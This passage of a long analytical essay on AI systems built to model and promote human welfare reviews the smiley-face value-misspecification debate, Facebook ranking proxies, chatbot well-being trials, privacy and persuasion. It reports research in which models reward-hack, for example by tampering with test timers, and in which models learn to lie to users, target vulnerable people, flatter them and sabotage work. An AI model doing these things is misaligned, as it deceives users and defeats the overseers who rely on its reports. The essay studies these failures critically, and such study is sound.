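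But a machine that dismissed every adaptive preference would dismiss many sensible ones. Someone who can no longer run may come to love swimming, and this doesn't make the new preference a mistake. In 2009, Donald Bruckner defended many adaptive preferences and proposed judging them by whether the person would endorse them on reflection. Whether the woman who never went to school would endorse hers might depend on which other lives the machine showed her first.

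## Would a system that understands happiness also aim at it?

Every design so far assumes that the machine aims at what people want or at how well their lives go. In June 2006, Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about whether training could produce such a machine. Yudkowsky thought that a machine trained to value human smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, no matter how intelligent it was.

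### The smiley-face dispute

Hibbard proposed in 2001 that engineers train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their reward. In a May 2003 message that Hibbard quotes, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. He argued that it would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. In the 2006 draft chapter, the mannequins became smiley faces the size of molecules.

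Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than any human does, so a tiny picture would not fool it. In his public reply, he accused Yudkowsky of assuming a contradiction by describing a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky replied on 6 June in a message that Hibbard keeps on his website. He wrote that nobody gives the machine its code to review and reject if the code does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code". A result that looks foolish to the programmers is foolish only compared with what they wanted.

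He illustrated this with a story about the US Army. Yudkowsky tells it more fully in *Magical Categories* (2008), where he admits that it may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees without tanks. The network then sorted another 100 photos correctly, but did no better than chance on the army's own photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky thought that a planet-sized network would have made the same mistake.

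### Telling things apart and sorting them

In a message of 12 June, also on Hibbard's website, Yudkowsky wrote that being able to tell two things apart is different from sorting them the way people want. A computer can tell two photos apart by checking whether any pixel differs, but it needs a rule to sort them into tanks and forests, and the photos don't contain that rule.

His example has two sets of data. In the first, people have marked three human smiles as positive and twelve other things as negative. The machine learns from these, becomes superintelligent, and then meets 18 new things that nobody has marked. At least two rules fit everything it has learned:

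| | "A smiling human" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
|---|---|---|
| **First set, marked by people** | | |
| 3 human smiles | Positive | Positive |
| 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars | Negative | Negative |
| **Second set, unmarked** | | |
| 2 human smiles | Positive | Positive |
| 3 molecular smiley faces | Negative | Positive |
| 13 dogs, cats, boats, galaxies and tiny factories | Negative | Negative |

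There are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to sort the second set, and the marks on the first set alone don't rule out any of them. Every learner therefore needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. More computing power doesn't guarantee that the machine's bias will match ours.

Correcting the machine might not help either. While it is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody tells it that they don't count. Yudkowsky argued that once it can make them, their vast number would outweigh people's frowns.

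Hibbard replied on 15 June that people constantly rely on agreement about how to classify things, and that they agree well enough to understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent learner would classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He conceded that some cases are ambiguous, but said almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

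Hibbard had built this idea into a design in 2004. One set of learning processes would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. Another set would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between this design and the old one. In *Magical Categories* he predicted that the machine would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

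Yudkowsky dismissed Hibbard's six conditions, including the models of every person, as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He thought they took the wrong path to a solution and didn't address his criticism. This is fair to five of the six, which concern how the machine weighs people and predicts their lives. A machine that counted smiley faces as happy people could average their happiness correctly and still fill the galaxy with smiley faces. But Hibbard's first condition is relevant to the criticism. It requires the machine to keep relearning how to recognise people and their emotions, which gives people a chance to correct it. Yudkowsky's only comment on this condition was that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do", and Hibbard accepted the new wording.

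### How good is the argument?

Yudkowsky's argument has five premises:

1. The designers train a machine on examples of happiness, and whatever rule it learns becomes its goal.
2. Many rules fit the examples but disagree about cases outside them.
3. A superintelligence can create cases that never came up in training.
4. It will create whatever scores highest under its rule.
5. Finding out that the designers meant something else doesn't change its goal.

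If the machine has learned the wrong rule, it may do something terrible, and greater intelligence will only make it better at doing so.

Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails because none of these premises is that the machine mistakes smiley faces for people. It may know the difference but have a goal for which the difference doesn't matter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, pointed out in 2017 that people use contraception even though they know evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction. In *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?* Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares imagine a machine whose only goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. It could understand happiness completely and still have no reason to make fewer cubes.

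Hibbard's point about consensus is better because it gives a reason to doubt that the machine will learn the wrong rule. But a machine can learn from people's agreement only through some sign of it, such as a person saying yes. As long as the machine can't deceive anyone, "do what people would agree to if they understood it" and "do what gets people to say yes" fit the same record. Once it can deceive people, the two rules lead to different actions.

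Yudkowsky's argument is also incomplete, because it shows that a machine could learn the wrong rule but not how likely this is. The 262,144 ways of sorting the second set matter little if the learner is strongly biased toward the ones that people prefer. Designers can also label cases that don't exist yet, for instance by giving the machine a drawing of a molecular smiley face marked negative. Yudkowsky answers that nobody can think of every case in advance. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody was on life support then.

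Hibbard later admitted a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He wrote that his machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and that this made the smiley-face argument moot. The two failures are more alike than he allowed, since in both the machine finds an easier way to raise its score than the one its designer intended. But a machine that modifies people hasn't misclassified anything, so teaching it to recognise humans better would not stop it.

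### Does the machine have the concept?

The dispute runs together three ways in which a machine could fail:

- It lacks the concept of happiness, as the network in the army story lacked the concept of a tank.
- It has the concept, but its training rewarded something else. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that knows exactly what a human smile is, and that wires people's faces into permanent smiles.
- Its concept is sound in familiar situations but fails in situations unlike the training data.

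Language models have made the first failure much less likely. They can explain why a smile may hide grief, and why a sculpture of a smiling person isn't happy. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports finding representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. But understanding what happiness is isn't enough to predict what would make a particular person happy, and language models still do that poorly.

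Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4's sensible answers to ethical questions should change the minds of Yudkowsky and his colleagues about how hard it is to specify human values. Barnett distinguishes specifying these values from understanding them. Specifying them requires something that designers can consult about how good any outcome is. He expected GPT-4's successors to judge outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

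Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a device that can bring about any outcome its user specifies. A man asks it to move his mother away from the centre of a burning building, and the building explodes, throwing her body into the air. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay concerns what designers would have to get a superintelligence to want, not what it could understand.

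The older texts give each side some support. In a message of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky already treated it as irrelevant whether a superintelligence would know what its makers meant. But *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data can fully define. Language models convey those boundaries far better than that essay would lead one to expect.

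They also do so early, which matters because designers need the concept while they can still shape the machine's goals. Rob Bensinger, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues, has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted that AI would be this good at language so soon. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* also says that today's models learn very early what people mean by helpfulness and honesty, but that a model can know this without being motivated by it.

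### Knowing what people meant and doing something else

Some critics think a machine with this much understanding would correct itself. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sides with Hibbard and calls the smiley-face story incoherent. He argues that a superintelligence would know its own reasoning can go wrong, so it would take its programmers' horror as evidence of an error. He thinks the story applies only to rigid, logic-based machines, not to systems that weigh many weak constraints at once, as human brains do.

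Today's language models are closer to Loosemore's second kind of system, and their developers train them much as Hibbard proposed in 2004. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Models trained this way usually do what their users mean, which supports Hibbard.

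But the method also produces *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the measure instead of doing the task. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that learn to get high ratings from the reward model or human evaluators, for example by fabricating evidence for their answers.

A model might do this because it misunderstands the task, so cases in which it demonstrably understands the task are more informative. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that leading models had cheated on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the timer that measured their programs' speed. After OpenAI's model o3 had cheated, METR asked it ten times whether its solution was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. This is strong evidence against Loosemore's expectation,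 because o3 could recognise the error but had made it anyway.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) suggests that understanding a task can contribute to cheating on it. In its programming experiments, models visibly cheated only once they showed, when questioned directly, that they could reason about the difference between passing the tests and doing the task. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen this ability, while safety training partly suppressed the cheating. The same knowledge can therefore lead to different behaviour, depending on what else the training has rewarded.

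*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a variant given further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that treats the comparison as suggestive evidence about a single family of models. R1-Zero still did not cheat in most cases, so the extra training had not made it pursue only reward. But if a superintelligence made irreversible decisions about people's lives, even a 0.6% rate could be disastrous.

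None of these tests involved happiness, but a programming test resembles a satisfaction survey in that each measures something that normally accompanies the real goal. If a machine were rewarded according to people's ratings of their lives, the equivalent of tampering with the timer would be changing the ratings without improving the lives.

### Goals that hold only in familiar situations

A machine can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a software agent to collect a coin that was always at the far right of the level in a simple video game. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far right, still skilfully avoiding obstacles. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as Yudkowsky's two rules fit the same 15 examples.

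The agent ignored the coin much less often when the researchers moved it in a small share of the training levels, which partly supports Hibbard. Relearning can correct a goal this way if somebody notices which cases are missing from the training while the machine can still be retrained.

Language models show a similar pattern. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It also began to deceive people and sabotage other work, which nobody had trained it to do. Safety training with ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so talking with it would not have revealed the remaining problem.

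Good behaviour in tests can also mislead when it comes from misunderstanding the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in small grid worlds where the visible reward differed from a hidden safety objective. The models scored well on the reward and badly on safety. Because the safety objective was hidden, these scores don't show that the models understood what the designers wanted. But some of the behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding, so it might disappear in a model that understood the task better.

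A welfare machine would constantly face unfamiliar cases, because it could create them. Suppose it could copy a contented man's mind into a computer and run a million copies. People disagree about whether these would be a million happy people, one happy person, or none. Hibbard promised only that the machine's judgments would match people's where people agree with one another, so his promise doesn't cover this case. If the machine's rule counted each copy as a happy person, it might make billions more before anyone had settled whether the copies were happy.

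## What has happened when real systems acted on measures of people's satisfaction?

Companies already run systems that decide what people see or read based on some measure of what those people like. None of these systems is close to a superintelligence or has a full model of anyone's welfare, but they are useful as small tests because we can compare the measure a company tried to raise with what happened to the people using the system.

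### Facebook's points for "meaningful" contact

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, partly because of an idea about well-being. A month earlier, company researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had asked in *Hard Questions* whether people connect meaningfully online or just consume trivial updates at the expense of time with loved ones. GBH (2018) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for our well-being. According to Fortune (2018), he told product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and to help people have more meaningful social interactions. The head of the News Feed, Mosseri (2018), explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the system would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends and show them higher up.

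Facebook counted interactions because it had no direct way to measure how meaningful they were. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports that a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Without the multipliers, a photo of a new baby with 100 likes and 5 significant comments would score 250, while a political insult with 10 likes and 50 significant but angry comments would score 1,510.

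The change had some of the effects Facebook wanted. Users found posts from close contacts more meaningful, and the decline in comments slowed. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Publishers and politicians had also adapted to the formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the change. Facebook's researchers found that false, toxic and violent content was unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula favoured.

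Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. The company did this for civic and health information in 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced false content. But an internal memo records that Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it significantly reduced the "meaningful social interactions" score, even though Facebook had introduced that score as a proxy for something else.

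A more capable system could avoid this mistake by reading the comments and telling a quarrel from a conversation. But publishers would still adapt to whatever it rewarded, and its owners would still have other aims. Facebook's documents show that it made the change partly because it feared losing users, who were commenting and posting less. The internal findings mostly concern the feed's content and people's opinions of it, so they don't show whether anyone's life got better or worse.

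### Outside tests of better feeds

Later experiments measured effects on people directly. Researchers working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, reduced reshares in one experiment and restored chronological feeds in another. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither change affected political polarisation.

Stray and colleagues then tested alternative rankings without the platforms' cooperation, by giving 9,386 people a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Some participants kept the normal ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives, such as a feed that favoured posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans. Across the five alternatives, polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, a very small change. Well-being did not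 change, and participants reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a change by the platforms themselves might have a larger effect.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used a similar extension to hide toxic posts from some of the 664 people in a six-week study. Those people's symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 56th percentile. Their loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no effect on mental health, so the harm did not come from missing posts in general.

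The researchers suggest that hostile posts also show people what their friends and political allies are arguing about. This fits their finding that the harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers. The study was fairly small, and Stray and colleagues found no harm to well-being across their five rankings, one of which moved toxic posts down the feed. But if the result holds, an intervention based on a sensible theory of what makes people unhappy made them unhappier. A superintelligence might avoid this error, but only if it modelled how a post affects someone's sense of connection to others as well as how they react to reading it.

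A system's effect on well-being also depends on which options it can choose from. In two earlier experiments that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite, people who deactivated Facebook before an American election improved on measures of well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations in one experiment and about 0.06 in the other. A system that only ranks posts cannot choose deactivation, however accurately it models its users.

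### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

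OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9:

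| Weight on users' thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Training favours the honest answer until users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings get a third of the weight. It then starts to favour flattery, even if nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later said that releasing the new version was the wrong decision. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post on its community forum, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

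This account comes from OpenAI, which describes the thumbs signal as a likely but unproven cause. Still, the case shows that a model can please its test users and be bad enough to withdraw. OpenAI noticed the problem within days because the flattery was obvious, and restored the old version in about 24 hours. A more capable system might flatter people too subtly for anyone to notice. If it had also made decisions about their lives, restoring an older version would not undo those decisions.

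### Learning whom to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulations that such training could go much further. The researchers started with a small language model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

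In one task, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. They gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about urges to do things like take drugs and rated the model highly if it encouraged them, so it learned to do so within a few rounds.

Not all real users would reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the second task with a group in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either.

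The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. People who judged a system built to promote welfare by its stated reasons could be misled in the same way.

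The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which answers they would reward, so the results don't show how often real users would reward manipulation. But they suggest that a model trained this way can learn to identify such users even if there are only a few. The small model needed only a few hints about each simulated user, and a welfare model would contain far more information about each person.

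### What people like and how they fare weeks later

Several trials have compared how much people liked a chatbot, or how far they trusted it, with how they were doing some weeks later:

- Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.
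- Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave 2,028 British adults a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations so that some versions sought a relationship with the user and others kept their distance.
- Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot.
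- Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly gave some of 486 American students a well-being app with an AI chatbot for six weeks, while the rest waited.

| Trial | Sign that people liked or trusted it | Result weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues: personal advice | 76% said they had followed the advice, against 60% after talking about hobbies | No difference in well-being from the hobby group |
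| Kirk and colleagues: relationship-seeking AI | 11 points more engaging (out of 100) than the distant versions at first, 4 points by the twentieth session | No discernible benefit to psychological or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: flattering AI | 54.6% of 500 people in a separate test preferred it to neutral and challenging versions | Satisfaction with real social life of 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 with the neutral AI |
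| Cachia and colleagues: well-being app | Students used it 3.5 days a week on average, though they had to use it only twice | Positive feelings 0.33 standard deviations higher than in the waiting group |

People responded well to all four, but only the app improved well-being. A system that learned from these signs of approval alone could not have distinguished the app from the flattering chatbot.

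The advice trial suggests that it is easier for a machine to change what people do than to make them better off. More than 60% of participants followed even high-stakes advice. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone two to three weeks later. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

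In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people liked the relationship-seeking versions less as the weeks passed but grew more attached to them. They found these versions less engaging and felt less understood by them, but were increasingly sad when conversations ended. A developer who trained a model on ratings from the first session would have overestimated how much people would enjoy that model a month later.

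The harm in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial was small. People who used the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one, and their general mood was no worse. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seemed to partly explain why they were less satisfied with those people. In the separate test, people who chose the flattering version tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

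The app tested by Cachia and colleagues encouraged students to do things with other people, and those who used it felt less lonely and had a stronger sense of belonging. It did not reduce depression or anxiety. The study compared the app with no app, so some of the benefit may have come from getting attention or expecting to feel better. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a longer-lasting benefit from a 2026 trial by Angelucci and colleagues, in which an AI therapy app improved distressed women's symptoms of depression and anxiety by 0.29 standard deviations after six months. So machines can improve how people feel, at least when their makers design them for a specific problem and measure the result.

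Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, have had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which the chatbots relieved loneliness for up to a week, and a study in which daily texts with a randomly chosen person helped more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 users of the companion service Character.AI and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. But the study did not randomly assign people to use chatbots, and 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey.

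### Does knowing the person help?

Some of the trials also tested whether a chatbot does more good when it has information about the individual, which is the central idea of a welfare model. Luettgau and colleagues gave some versions of GPT-4o access to each participant's background and questionnaire answers. People followed the personalised advice slightly more often (77.7% of the time versus 73.6%) and had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than people given unpersonalised advice. They still did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies.

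Kirk and colleagues found that letting the model remember earlier conversations did not make it more engaging or likeable. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than its access to personal information did. The chatbots in these trials had information from only a survey or a few conversations, so the trials are a weak test of what a detailed model of someone's life could do.

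### What developers say and what they measure

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that it gives significant weight to aligning its models' values with people's welfare. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over it even if early testers liked the model. It also said it would treat deeply personal advice as part of its safety work, because far more people had begun to ask for such advice.

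These commitments concern how a model behaves, so a developer can check them by reading its answers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one such check, Anthropic's 2026 analysis of real conversations with its model Claude, in which sycophancy was most common in relationship advice. But a count of flattering answers doesn't measure how the people who received them fared.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes.

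In one trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people may turn to a chatbot when they are becoming lonely for other reasons. A company that tracked only hours of use might take heavy use as a sign that its product was making people happy.

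## What dangers come from having such models at all?

Even if a system had accurate models of everyone and aimed at their welfare, someone would have had to collect the data, and someone could steal the models or give the system a different aim. The simulated people might also have interests of their own.

### What the system would have to observe

Hibbard's system would learn by watching everyone. Forecasting individual lives well would require private details, such as the fights between Hennessey and her mother that the survey missed. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine how a machine could serve human values without such intrusion. He suggests a contract in which people let the system model them, and in return it counts their values when choosing its actions.

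Hibbard also describes two ways to opt out. In the first, a person has no surrogate, but the system still observes and models them and counts their values. In the second, the system ignores their values and observes them only incidentally, for instance when they talk to someone it is observing. Hibbard says only other people's compassion would then protect them. Anyone who wants privacy must therefore give up their say in what a superintelligence does, which makes it hard to say that everyone else consents freely. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, argue that people should be able to refuse such models without losing access to work, education, care or public services.

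Opting out might not bring much privacy either. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most. They estimated how often an ideal program could predict a user's next word. Given only the posts of enough contacts, it could reach about 61% accuracy, and adding the user's own posts would raise this only to 64%. They concluded that a platform could keep about 95% of its potential accuracy after someone deleted their account.

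That figure exaggerates how much friends reveal, because posts by unrelated users were already enough for 51% accuracy. Contacts alone added about 10 of the 13 percentage points gained beyond that, or three-quarters. Predicting someone's words is also different from predicting how their life will go.

Data from friends can reveal specific facts about a person too. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) describes how a social network could use its members' contact lists to infer the age, home or sexual orientation of people who never joined. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* reports that the British company Cambridge Analytica obtained data from about 70 million American Facebook profiles through an app that was installed 270,000 times. The app also collected information about users' friends, so each installation exposed about 260 profiles on average.

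Private messages raise the same problem. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that imitated one of the researchers from ten years of his messages, which involved 2,949 other people who had not explicitly consented. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read a user's Apple Messages, and the other person in each conversation gets no notice and cannot opt out. European data protection law exempts what individuals do with their own correspondence for household purposes, but Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this exemption is not permission. They want messaging platforms to notify the other person and honour a refusal for each conversation.

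Removing names gives limited protection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), AI agents correctly identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News after the researchers removed direct identifiers from their profiles. When the agents named someone, they were right 90% of the time, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had once linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

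European law gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that these rights are hard to use against an inference. They imagine Diego, a patient whose clinic tests possible treatments on a model of him. He could correct a wrong date in his file, but he couldn't easily correct a reaction the model simulated. They propose adding rights to know that a model exists, to dispute its inferences and to have it retired.

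People who refuse to be modeled pose another problem for a system meant to model everyone. To forecast Bella's childhood, the system needs a model of her father. If he refuses, it must either forecast her life less accurately or model him without his consent, which Bonagiri and colleagues call building a *shadow twin*.

### From satisfying people to persuading them

A model that predicts what would satisfy someone must also represent what they fear and whom they trust. Bonagiri and colleagues note that a prediction that helps a therapist avoid shaming a patient could also help a platform choose the most exploitative message. Han, Devkota and colleagues' *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (2026) already uses digital twins to predict how effective a particular person will find a message. *OdysSim* (2026), which describes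 a system for simulating human behaviour, warns that people could use such systems to generate tailored manipulation at scale.

So far, however, personal information seems to have made AI only slightly more persuasive. The largest test is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. A model instructed only to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and one instructed to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Personal information, such as the participant's initial view and reasons for it, added 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

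The effect appears much larger in an earlier trial, but that trial's main figure does not measure personalisation alone. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, found that people who debated GPT-4 when it had basic facts about them had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated humans. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives 81.2% for the version published in 2025, which would raise an even chance to 64%. Both figures compare GPT-4 with human opponents, not with GPT-4 without the facts. GPT-4 without the facts also did better than humans, though not significantly.

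Other results are mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a persuader with an inaccurate model may do better with a generic appeal.

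AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, compared with 22% in the least persuasive condition and the 20% expected from random choice. Participants in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tended to follow an AI assistant over an expert even when the assistant had no information about them.

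Persuasion is harder when people choose what to talk about. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity, since 40% of the people given the secretly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned the policy, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform.

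These findings are more reassuring about today's chatbots than about welfare models. The chatbots had only a few facts about each person, and current digital twins can barely tell one person from another. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that personalisation adds options without removing any, since a persuader can always use the best generic message instead. It says the more useful question is how much the best use of personal information could add.

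An accurate model of a person would let a persuader test arguments before using one. Suppose one argument in fifty would change a particular voter's mind. A persuader who picks one at random succeeds 2% of the time, but one who can first try 100 arguments on a perfect model of the voter has an 87% chance of finding one that works. A system that helped to arrange people's work, news and friendships would also have many more opportunities to persuade them than a chatbot that has to wait for the right subject to come up.

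### Who controls the models, and who could check them?

Hibbard expected knowledge of everyone to bring power over politics and economics, and that power would belong to whoever controlled the models. For example, the AI of his imagined corporation Omniscience could use its knowledge of who influences whom to promote public policies that benefit the company, without persuading most voters directly. Hibbard compares asking a person to understand the AI's model of society to asking them for the square root of a billion-digit number without a calculator. The AI would also have learned this model by itself, so engineers could not build in the detailed safeguards they give a self-driving car.

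A good aim would not remove this danger, because someone could change the aim and keep the models. Hibbard shows how little would have to change. In one of his equations, each person's rating has its own weight, which might depend on how many shares in the company they own. Suppose the owner rates future A at 0.9 and nine other people rate it at 0.2, while all ten rate future B at 0.6:

| Owner's share of the total weight | Score of A | Score of B | The machine chooses |
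|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, the same as everyone else | 0.27 | 0.60 | B |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.60 | A |

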